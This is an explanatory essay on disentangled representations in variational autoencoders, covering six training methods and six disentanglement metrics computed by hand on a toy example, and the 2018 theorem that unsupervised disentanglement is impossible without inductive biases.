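# Whether disentanglement metrics agree, and what the 2018 challenge to unsupervised disentanglement means for comparing methods

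## What a disentangled representation is and how the field stood in 2018

A disentangled representation is a description of data in which separate numbers represent separate underlying properties. For pictures of fruit, one number would give the colour and another the size. In the 2010s researchers built neural networks meant to find such descriptions without labels for the properties, and devised several metrics to score how well the networks did. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) cast doubt on much of this work in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first posted in November 2018. They proved that finding such descriptions without labels is impossible without built-in assumptions, and trained more than 12,000 models to compare six methods under six metrics.

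*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of 737,280 test images, gives the simplest illustration of the idea. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and every combination occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280). These five properties are called the factors of variation, or factors for short.

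A representation is the list of numbers that a trained network outputs for an image, and each number is called a code. In the 2018 study, each image's 4,096 pixels were reduced to ten codes. Suppose two of the ten record where the shape is. One network might output the horizontal and vertical positions, and another might output their sum and difference. Both pairs hold the same information, because either can be calculated from the other. But if the shape slides to the right, only one number changes in the first network and both change in the second, so the first representation is disentangled with respect to position and the second is entangled. Locatello and colleagues pointed out that there was no agreed formal definition beyond this intuition.

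People wanted such representations partly because they are easier to interpret. If one code tracks size and nothing else, an engineer can name it. They were also expected to transfer to new situations. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, imagine a simulator that sets shape, colour and size independently, so it can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. A classifier that relies on the shape code alone would work on all of them. It should also need fewer labelled examples, because it has less to learn. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, add that one can remove an unwanted factor by ignoring its codes. This could help with fairness. If one code of a face representation held gender, a bank could delete that code before a program made a loan decision. Much of this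 was still expectation in 2018, and Locatello and colleagues knew of no earlier work that showed the benefits convincingly.

### Variational autoencoders and the six methods

All six methods in the 2018 study are versions of one kind of network, the variational autoencoder or VAE. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. For a dSprites image it works like this:

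1. The encoder takes the image and outputs two numbers for each code, a mean μ and a spread σ.
2. The program draws a value for each code from the bell curve with that mean and spread: z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise.
3. The decoder turns the drawn values back into an image.
4. Training adjusts both networks to lower a loss, which is the sum of two terms.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the mismatch between the decoder's image and the original. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's bell curve with a standard one of mean 0 and spread 1, and for a single code it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A code with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a divergence of zero, but it carries no information. A code with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a divergence of about 3.8.

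The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the two terms as competing. The decoder can tell 32 positions apart only if the means are far apart or the spreads are narrow, and either one raises the KL term. After training, researchers normally drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

No term in this loss refers to factors. Each of the six methods changes the KL term or adds a penalty, and each has a setting, the regularisation strength, that controls how strongly that change or penalty affects training.

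β-VAE, the method of Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a blob that varied only in its two position coordinates. The VAE spread the two factors over four codes, and the β-VAE used two. Their explanation turns on the noise. Some factors matter more than others for reconstruction and deserve less noise, and since a VAE sets the noise code by code, the cheapest arrangement puts such factors in codes of their own.

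AnnealedVAE comes from the same paper. It penalises the gap between the KL term and a target C, and raises C slowly during training so that the model can encode one factor after another. Burgess and colleagues tested this idea on a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors as input. At 3.1 nats (a unit of information), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

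A high β blurs reconstructions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the blur to the KL term. Averaged over the data set, this term is the sum of the information that the codes hold about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the standard normal distribution. β-VAE penalises both, so it loses information about the image. Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on the total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the codes that is zero only when they are independent. To estimate it, they train an extra network to tell real lists of codes from lists with the values shuffled between images.

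β-TCVAE penalises the same quantity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, estimate it directly from each batch of training images, with no extra network.

Kumar and colleagues use covariance, a simpler measure of dependence. DIP-VAE-I penalises any covariance between the means of different codes and keeps the variance of each mean near 1. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the randomly drawn values instead. When there are more codes than factors, DIP-VAE-I uses every code and may split one factor across several, while DIP-VAE-II lets a spare code contain noise.

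The common strategy is to push the codes towards statistical independence and hope that disentanglement follows. The methods' inventors knew that it might not. Kim and Mnih note that codes carrying no information have a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues note that older techniques such as principal component analysis also produce independent codes, which generally don't line up with the factors.

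### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) distinguish three requirements within the idea of "separate numbers for separate properties."

Modularity means each code depends on at most one factor. A shower with a mixer lever is modular, because one movement controls the flow and another controls the temperature, while a shower with separate hot and cold taps is not, because each tap affects both.

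Compactness means that each factor sits in a single code (Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few"). A form with one box for feet and another for inches splits a person's height across two boxes. Each box holds only information about height, so the form is modular but not compact.

Explicitness means one can recover the values of the factors from the representation. A weather report that gives the temperature as "mild" instead of 14 degrees is not explicit, because one cannot recover the exact temperature from it. Ridgeway and Mozer also ask that the recovery be simple, for instance a weighted sum of the codes.

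The properties come apart easily. Take images that vary only in size *s* and horizontal position *x*:

| Codes | Modular? | Compact? | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* and *x* | yes | yes | yes |
| *s*, the tens digit of *x*, the units digit of *x* | yes | no | yes |
| *s* + *x* and *s* − *x* | no | no | yes |
| *s*, and a code that is always 0 | yes | for size only | no |

A metric for modularity alone would not penalize the last row, even though the representation there no longer encodes the position. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore measure explicitness as well.

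Researchers disagreed about compactness in particular. Rotation is the standard counterexample. If an angle is stored as one number, 359° and 1° lie far apart although the two images look nearly the same. Storing the angle's sine and cosine instead puts them close together but requires a second code. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement. Yet most of the recent methods and metrics assumed it, according to *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), and *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) still describes it as "a point of contention".

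The vocabulary is also inconsistent. Many authors use "disentanglement" for the whole idea. Others, following a 2018 paper by Eastwood and Williams, use it for modularity alone, and call compactness "completeness" and explicitness "informativeness". Two papers can therefore both report high disentanglement but be referring to different things. Below, "disentanglement" refers to the general idea and "modularity" to the single property.

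### New methods, new metrics

At first researchers judged disentanglement by eye. They varied one code, held the others fixed, and looked at the resulting sequence of decoded images. Kim and Mnih considered this too slow and too subjective for comparing methods, since a fair comparison would require looking through many such sequences for many images and training runs.

Disentanglement metrics were usually introduced alongside the methods they would evaluate. Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score in the β-VAE paper, and Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score in the FactorVAE paper. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) came with β-TCVAE, SAP with the two DIP-VAEs, and the Modularity score with Ridgeway and Mozer's own training method. Of the six methods, only AnnealedVAE came without a metric, and its paper relied on pictures instead. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau,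 Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) observes that new metrics were often used to highlight benefits that existing ones did not capture.

This need not be dishonest. Kim and Mnih, for example, had found a real fault in the BetaVAE score. But each new method did well on a measure its own authors had chosen, and the experimental conditions also differed. The original DIP-VAE experiments used batches of 400 images and the β-TCVAE experiments used batches of 2,048, while Locatello and colleagues later used batches of 64 for every method. On dSprites, Chen and colleagues counted four factors and treated shape as noise.

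If all the metrics put models in roughly the same order, the choice of metric would matter little. The usual check is a rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). It ignores the size of the scores and looks only at the ranking. Here are five invented models under two invented metrics:

| Model | First metric | Rank | Second metric | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
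| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 3 | 0.22 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.10 | 5 |
| E | 0.50 | 5 | 0.15 | 4 |

Spearman's version, which Locatello and colleagues use, is based on the difference *d* between a model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Four of the models here differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version compares pairs of models. The two metrics order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way and two differently (A with B, D with E), which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. One large disagreement lowers Spearman's figure more than Kendall's. If the second metric had put E first and left the others in the order A, B, C, D, Spearman's figure would drop to 0 and Kendall's to 0.2.

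Two metrics with a correlation of 0.8 can still disagree about which model is best. In the table, A scores highest on the first metric and B scores highest on the second. Carbonneau and colleagues say that real disentanglement metrics can also correlate and still lead a researcher to select different models.

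## Six scores calculated on the same small example

Metrics can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, and working all six out by hand on one small case shows where the disagreement comes from. Take pictures of apples that vary in only two factors, size (small or large) and colour (green or red). The factors are independent and each value turns up half the time, so the four kinds of apple are equally common. Three imaginary networks give them these codes:

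| Apple | Separate | Copied | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| small green | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| small red | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| large green | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| large red | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Separate has one code for size and one for colour. Copied stores size twice and colour once. Merged has a single code for both factors, equal to 2 × size + colour. We assume each has ten codes in total, like the networks in the 2018 study, and that the remaining codes are dead, meaning they stay at 0 for every image.

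Separate is modular and compact. Copied is modular but not compact, because size takes up two codes. Merged has one code that depends on both factors, so it is compact but not modular. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) draw the same contrast with rectangles in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*. They compare four codes (the length, its square, the width and its cube) with a single code for the whole rectangle.

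All three networks keep all the information about the apple. But colour is awkward to read from Merged because it alternates (green, red, green, red) as the code rises from 0 to 3, which will matter for SAP.

The calculations below follow Locatello and colleagues, who reimplemented all six metrics with some changes, such as treating every factor as discrete.

### Two scores that hold a factor fixed

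The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores both measure how well one can tell from the codes which factor stayed the same across a batch. For example, if every apple in a batch is the same size, a code that stores size should stay the same while the other codes vary.

For the BetaVAE score, the program does the following:

1. It picks a factor at random, and a value for it.
2. It draws two batches of 64 images that all share this value. The other factors vary freely.
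3. It encodes the images, pairs each one in the first batch with one in the second, and takes the absolute difference between the two images in every code.
4. It averages the 64 differences. For code j the result is dⱼ = (1/64) Σ |zⱼ − z′ⱼ|, where z and z′ are the representations of the two images in a pair.
5. The list of averages, labelled with the factor from step 1, becomes one training example for a linear classifier (a logistic regression).

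The classifier learns from 10,000 such examples to name the fixed factor. The score is its accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

Two random apples differ in colour half the time, so a colour code has an average difference of about 0.5 when colour varies. The typical averages for the live codes are:

| Fixed factor | Separate | Copied | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| colour | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

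A linear classifier can tell the two rows apart perfectly for Separate and for Copied, so both score 1. Merged scores 0.99, even though its only active code mixes the two factors. Within a pair, that code differs by 0 or 1 when size is fixed and by 0 or 2 when colour is fixed. Over 64 pairs, the average difference is therefore about 0.5 or about 1, with standard deviations of about 0.06 and 0.13. A cut-off between the two averages is right about 99% of the time.

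The score can also be perfect when a network ignores one of the factors. Suppose a network stores size and ignores colour. Its one active code has an average difference of 0 with size fixed and about 0.5 with colour fixed, so the classifier recognises colour by elimination, gets everything right, and gives the network a score of 1. Kim and Mnih found this fault in the BetaVAE score. In general, a network needs to separate only K − 1 of K factors to reach 100%. They also criticised the use of a linear classifier, because its accuracy can depend on how one trains it and because it allows a factor to correspond to a combination of codes.

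Their FactorVAE score replaces the classifier with a vote:

1. The program encodes 10,000 random images, records the variance of each code, and drops any code whose variance is below 0.05. This removes the dead codes.
2. It picks a factor and a value, and draws one batch of 64 images that share the value.
3. It calculates the variance of each code within the batch and divides it by the variance from step 1.
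4. It notes which code has the lowest ratio. That is one vote linking this code to the fixed factor.

After 10,000 votes, each code stands for the factor it received the most votes for. The score is the share of 5,000 further batches in which the code with the lowest ratio stands for the right factor. The division in step 3 matters because a network may store one factor on a scale from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100.

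The ratios for the apples come out as follows:

| Fixed factor | Separate | Copied | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 |
| colour | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

Separate and Copied both have a FactorVAE score of 1. When size is fixed, Copied's two size codes tie for the lowest ratio, but a vote for either one correctly identifies size. Merged scores 0.5 because its only live code gets every vote, whichever factor is fixed, so the predicted factor is always the same. The score uses only the position of the lowest ratio and discards its value. A classifier that used the values, as the BetaVAE score uses its averages, would do well on Merged, because the ratios 0.2 and 0.8 are easily different enough to tell the factors apart.

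Random guessing would also score 0.5 here, because there are two factors. With the five factors of dSprites, it would score 0.2. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using this guessing level to rescale both scores closer to a range of 0 to 1, which would lower Merged's FactorVAE score to 0.

Both scores also need many images in which a chosen factor has a chosen value. dSprites can supply them because it contains every combination of factor values, but a collection of labelled photographs often can't.

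### Four scores that start from a factor-code matrix

MIG, SAP, the Modularity score and DCI-D need only images with known factor values. Each starts with a factor-code matrix, which has a row for every factor and a column for every code. Each entry measures how strongly that factor and code are related. The score then reduces the matrix to one number. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) treat how to estimate the matrix and how to summarise it as separate choices.

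| Score | Entry in the matrix | Summary compares | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | mutual information | codes, for each factor | compactness |
| SAP | accuracy of a linear classifier | codes, for each factor | compactness |
| Modularity score | mutual information | factors, for each code | modularity |
| DCI-D | importance in boosted trees | factors, for each code | modularity |

**MIG.** Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a code z reduces uncertainty about a factor v. It is defined as I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z), where H(v) is the factor's entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and H(v|z) is the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. Its mutual information with a code is 1 bit if the code determines its value and 0 if the code is unrelated to it.

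In practice one has to estimate it from a sample. Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images, cut the range of each code into 20 bins, and counted how often each bin occurred together with each factor value. The estimate is the sum of P(i, j) log₂[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] over all bins i and factor values j, where each P is a share of the images. Take the Merged code and colour. Four bins are in use, each holds a quarter of the apples, and each contains a single colour. Every term is therefore ¼ × log₂[¼ / (¼ × ½)] = ¼, and the four terms add up to 1 bit. The complete matrices, with one dead code shown for Merged, are:

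| Factor | Separate | Copied | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| colour | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Binning is harmless here, but it can lose detail. The 32 horizontal positions in dSprites carry 5 bits. If a code stores them perfectly and spaces them evenly, 12 of the 20 bins contain two positions each, and the estimate drops to 4.25 bits.

MIG takes each factor in turn and subtracts the second-highest entry in its row from the highest:

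MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best code; vₖ) − I(second-best code; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of factors. Chen and colleagues divided by the entropy to keep the result between 0 and 1, so that a factor with many values doesn't count for more than one with few. Their original version used randomly drawn codes and the whole data set, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the means and a sample of it.

For Separate, both factors have a gap of 1, so MIG is 1. For Copied, the gap for size is 0 (1 − 1) because two codes capture it equally, while the gap for colour is still 1, so MIG is 0.5. For Merged, both rows contain a 1 followed by zeros, so both gaps are 1. MIG is therefore 1, the same as for Separate, because the formula does not take into account whether the two 1s belong to the same code.

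**SAP.** This score also uses the gap between the best code and the second-best, but it fills the matrix differently. For every pair of a factor and a code, Locatello and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict the factor from that code alone, with 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points. With one code and a two-valued factor, such a classifier amounts to a single threshold: one answer below it, the other answer above. If Sⱼₖ is the accuracy with which code j predicts factor k, then

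SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (highest Sⱼₖ − second-highest Sⱼₖ)

Predictions of a two-valued factor from an unrelated code are right half the time. The gap for Separate is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both factors, so its SAP is 0.5. This is the maximum in this example, so a SAP of 0.5 does not indicate worse disentanglement than a MIG of 0.6. For Copied, the gap is 0 for size and 0.5 for colour, so its SAP is the average, 0.25.

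Merged's SAP score depends on the classifier. A threshold at 1.5 separates the small apples (0 and 1) from the large ones (2 and 3), so the gap for size is 0.5. Colour alternates along the code, so even the best single threshold, at 0.5 or 2.5, classifies only three of the four kinds of apple correctly. But an SVM penalises points by how far they fall on the wrong side, rather than counting errors, and because the pattern is symmetrical it puts the threshold in the middle, at 1.5. It then gets only two of the four kinds right, no better than the guess from a dead code. The gap for colour is therefore 0, and SAP is 0.25.

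A different classifier gives a different score for the same representation:

| Classifier for each code | Accuracy on colour | SAP for Merged |
|---|---|---|
| linear SVM, as in the 2018 study | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| best single threshold | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| decision tree with several thresholds | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row is a realistic alternative. Carbonneau and colleagues describe SAP with a decision tree for categorical factors, and a tree with enough splits would give Merged as high a SAP as Separate. For continuous factors, the original SAP used the fit of a linear regression. Locatello and colleagues switched to classification because all the factors in their data were discrete, and a regression on a category number, such as one for shape, makes little sense.

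**The Modularity score.** This score uses the same mutual information matrix as MIG but reads it by column. For each code it finds the factor with the highest mutual information, θⱼ, and checks how much the code reveals about all the other factors:

score of code j = 1 − Σ (mutual information with each other factor)² / (θⱼ² (K − 1))

The Modularity score is the average of the codes' scores. Every live code in Separate and Copied has one entry of 1 and one of 0, so each scores 1. The Merged code has two entries of 1, so it scores 1 − 1²/(1² × 1) = 0.

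These values leave out the dead codes, for which the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The problem is worse in real networks, where a nearly dead code usually has some faint, accidental relation to the factors. Suppose the estimates are 0.0012 bits for size and 0.0006 bits for colour. The score depends only on their ratio, so the code gets 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If Merged had nine such codes, its average would rise from 0 to 0.675. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the Modularity score has no way to discard dead codes. The unweighted average is still in use, for example in *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on representations of robot actions.

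The divisor K − 1 also makes the score lenient when there are many factors. With five factors, a code that is equally informative about two of them and unrelated to the other three scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

**DCI-D.** In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. DCI-D is the disentanglement score, and it measures modularity. Its matrix comes from classifiers that take all the codes as input at once. For each factor, Locatello and colleagues trained a set of gradient boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The matrix entry Rⱼₖ is the importance of code j for factor k, which is how much that code contributed to the trained classifier's predictions of the factor.

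The summary has three steps:

1. Divide the importances of each code by their sum, so that they become shares: pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σₖ Rⱼₖ.
2. Score each code by how concentrated its shares are: Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ pⱼₖ log pⱼₖ, with the logarithm to base K. The result is 1 if one factor has the whole share and 0 if all factors have equal shares.
3. Average the Dⱼ, weighting each code by its part of the total importance in the matrix.

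Dead codes contribute nothing to the predictions, so they have zero weight. For Separate, each code matters for only one factor, so DCI-D is 1. For Copied, the trees can use either size code, and the importance may be split evenly or unevenly between them. DCI-D is 1 either way, because both codes matter only for size. The Merged code alone predicts both factors, so its shares are ½ and ½. Since log₂ ½ = −1, its score is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and DCI-D is 0.

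The code that mixes two of the five factors gets 0.75 from the Modularity score. It would get 1 − log₅ 2 = 0.57 here if the two shares were equal, so even the two matrix scores for modularity use different scales for partial mixing.

### Why the scores rank Copied and Merged differently

| Score | Separate | Copied | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
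| MIG | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAP (linear SVM) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Modularity score (live codes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI-D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All six metrics rank Separate first or joint first, but MIG ranks Merged above Copied and DCI-D does the reverse. Over the three networks, the Spearman rank correlation between MIG and DCI-D is −0.5.

MIG penalises a factor that is spread over several codes, which is a failure of compactness, while DCI-D penalises a code that captures several factors, which is a failure of modularity. This difference, rather than the choice of matrix, causes the two metrics to disagree. The completeness score of Eastwood and Williams uses the same tree importances as DCI-D but compares the codes for each factor. If the trees rely equally on the two size codes of Copied, completeness for size is 1 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.70, with ten codes in all. Colour gets 1, so the average for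 Copied is 0.85. Merged gets 1, so completeness reverses the DCI-D ranking even though both scores use the same matrix.

MIG and SAP differ for the opposite reason. They summarise their matrices in nearly the same way, by subtracting the second-best code's score from the best code's, but the matrices themselves differ. MIG gives Merged the maximum score, while SAP gives it the same score as Copied. This is because mutual information registers any relation between code and colour, including an alternating one, which a linear classifier on a single code does not register. If SAP used a decision tree instead of the SVM, it would score Merged as high as Separate, as MIG does.

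Readers can use this example to check which properties a paper's metrics cover. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) evaluates disentanglement with the FactorVAE score and DCI-D. Copied gets full marks on both, so they don't show whether a method stores factors more than once. That may be acceptable, since many researchers don't think compactness is desirable. *L-VAE* (2025), on a variational autoencoder that learns its own β, selects its metrics by property, with MIG and SAP for compactness, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores for modularity, and further scores for explicitness. This is sensible, although the BetaVAE score is poor at detecting mixed factors, since Merged scores 0.99 on it.

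Trained networks can produce something like Merged. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies β-VAE's approach to sequences such as movement paths, reports that on simple data a large β can gather all the factor information in one code, and that MIG then becomes large. Its experiments left out such networks, which someone choosing β by MIG alone might have selected.

How often two metrics disagree therefore depends on which networks one compares. The scores also agree at the opposite extreme from Separate, on a network whose two codes are size + colour and size − colour, the apple version of the sum-and-difference codes for position. Both codes are related to both factors, so MIG, SAP, the Modularity score and DCI-D are all at or close to 0, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are at the guessing level of 0.5. If one compared only networks like this one and networks like Separate, the six metrics would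 correlate almost perfectly, but one could not tell from that correlation whether they measure the same property.

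## The theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot settle which representation is disentangled

All six scores compare a network's codes with factors that someone has already listed. The methods train only on the pictures, and more than one list of factors can fit the same pictures.

The four apples already show the problem. So far their factors have been size and colour, but size and "match" would also do, where an apple counts as a match if it is small and green or large and red:

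| Apple | Size | Colour | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| small green | small | green | yes |
| small red | small | red | no |
| large green | large | green | no |
| large red | large | red | yes |

Half of the small apples and half of the large ones are matches, so size and match are independent, just as size and colour are. A program that drew apples from their size and match would produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that used size and colour. The frequencies of the pictures therefore give no reason to call colour the real factor, though most people would.

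This example leaves one of the two factors, size, unchanged. Locatello and colleagues proved that the ambiguity is worse with continuous factors, because one can replace all the factors at once with new variables that each depend on every original factor.

### Theorem 1

Write v = (v₁, …, v_d) for the factors, with d at least 2. The theorem requires them to be continuous and independent, so that their joint density is a product: p(v) = p(v₁) × … × p(v_d). There are then infinitely many functions f that turn the factors into new variables v̂ = f(v) with these properties:

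- f is a bijection from the range of the factors to itself. One can calculate the new variables from the old and the old from the new, so no information is lost.
- P(v̂ ≤ u) = P(v ≤ u) for every u. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, and in particular they are independent too.
- ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere. A small change in any single factor changes all the new variables, except perhaps at points that together have probability zero.

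Locatello and colleagues call v and v̂ "completely entangled" with each other.

### The proof, worked for two factors

The proof constructs f in five steps, and only the third mixes the factors:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, gᵢ(vᵢ) = P(factor i ≤ vᵢ). A size that exceeds 84% of all sizes becomes 0.84. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value that has this percentile. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, this step is h = Φ⁻¹. It turns 0.50 into 0 and 0.84 into about 1.
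3. Multiply the list of normal values by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space about the origin and keeps all distances the same.
4. Turn the normal values back into percentiles.
5. Turn the percentiles back into values on the factors' original scales.

In one line, f(v) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(v)))).

Step 3 preserves the distribution because the joint density of independent standard normal values depends only on the distance from the origin, which A does not change. Steps 4 and 5 then undo steps 2 and 1. The conversion to normal values is necessary because pairs of uniform values fill a square, and rotating a square by, say, 30° changes the region it covers.

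Locatello and colleagues use a Householder matrix for A. They choose α between 0 and 0.5 and form a vector w whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Then A = I − 2wwᵀ, with 1 − 2wᵢ² on the diagonal and −2wᵢwⱼ elsewhere. (The paper's appendix omits the 2 in the off-diagonal expression, which does not affect the argument.) No entry of A is zero, and each α gives a different matrix, so the family of functions is infinite.

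With two factors and α = 0.1, w is (√0.1, √0.9) and A has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the factors are the horizontal and vertical position of a small square in a picture, both uniform between 0 and 1. Steps 1 and 5 then change nothing, and the rest goes as follows:

| Position | Normal values | After multiplying by A | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
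| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.79, 0.27 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.6, −0.8 | 0.27, 0.21 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0.2, −1.4 | 0.58, 0.08 |

The square moves only sideways between the first and second rows, and only vertically between the first and third, yet both new variables change each time. This holds everywhere because, by the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers from the other steps.

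This A is its own inverse, so f is too. Applying f to (0.79, 0.27) gives back (0.84, 0.50). There is therefore no mathematical reason to call the positions the original variables and the others the scrambled ones.

### What follows for unsupervised methods

Two programs could draw pictures of the square. The first picks a horizontal and a vertical position at random and draws the square there. The second picks values for the two new variables at random, converts them into a position with f⁻¹, and draws the square there. Both produce the same pictures with the same probabilities.

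An unsupervised method is trained only on the pictures, which are not enough to determine which program made them. Its codes can be disentangled with respect to one program's factors, but not with respect to both programs' factors. For example, if the codes are the horizontal and vertical position, they are disentangled with respect to the first program's factors and completely entangled with respect to the second's.

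Locatello points out in his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), that the problem remains even with infinitely many pictures, whereas even a simple supervised method such as nearest neighbours would eventually learn its task. Penalising dependence among the codes, as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE do, does not solve the problem either, because the total correlation of the two positions is zero, and so is that of the two new variables.

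### The older result on independent components

Statisticians had met this problem long before in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, such as single voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are normally distributed, one can't recover them, because any rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-normal sources can be recovered when the mixing is linear. For example, two independent sources with uniform distributions form a square when plotted against each other, and most rotations of that square give variables that are no longer independent, so one can rule those rotations out.

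With nonlinear mixing this remedy fails, since steps 1 and 2 of the proof can make any continuous source normal. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. Their construction works even for two quantities that are not independent, such as people's heights and weights. One can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and height could then be taken for one of the two independent sources. One could equally keep weight and replace height. Independence alone would allow any measured quantity to count as a source.

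Theorem 1 mostly extends this work, and Locatello and colleagues call their conclusion "perhaps unsurprising". According to the thesis, the 1999 result concerned alternative solutions to the ICA problem, while the new one shows that some of these alternatives are completely entangled with each other. Theorem 1 also covers noisy data and data with more dimensions than factors, such as images.

### What the theorem leaves open

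The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice, because a method may still learn the description of the data that people want. Locatello and colleagues conclude that this requires the method to be biased towards certain solutions and the data to be structured so that those solutions match the true factors.

The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes continuous factors, whereas the 2018 experiments used discrete ones. The apple example suggests that this difference matters little, since discrete factors can be ambiguous too.

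Most of the later replies concern another condition, that any program may have generated the data. At the centre of the picture, small changes in the second drawing program's two variables move the square in perpendicular directions, as changes in horizontal and vertical position do. But at (0.84, 0.50) the two directions are only about 63° apart. If we require separate factors to act at right angles everywhere, we can reject the second program and keep the first. The theorem does not rule out success under such a restriction.

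### Why variational autoencoders favour some descriptions

VAEs impose a restriction of roughly this kind, though nobody designed them to. Burgess and colleagues had suspected that the noise the encoder adds causes this, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved it in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

A VAE's idealised objective has no preferred directions. If all the codes are rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the objective's value stays the same. Real VAEs, however, add noise that is uncorrelated between codes, and under this constraint the rotation can change the objective's value.

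Their example has two codes, a and b, and a decoder with three outputs: 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in a affects the outputs much more than noise in b. If the noise has standard deviations σₐ and σ_b, the expected squared error is 50σₐ² + 3σ_b², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The KL term penalises precise codes, and in a simplified version of the loss it fixes the product σₐσ_b. The error is then smallest when b has much more noise than a, and its minimum is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, times that product.

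Rotating the codes by 45° and adjusting the decoder to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged if there were no noise. But the two codes then affect the outputs about equally, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error is 52.4 times the product. VAE training would therefore favour the original codes. With the best rotation, the lowest possible error is about 23.2 times the product, and the two codes' effects on the outputs are exactly perpendicular.

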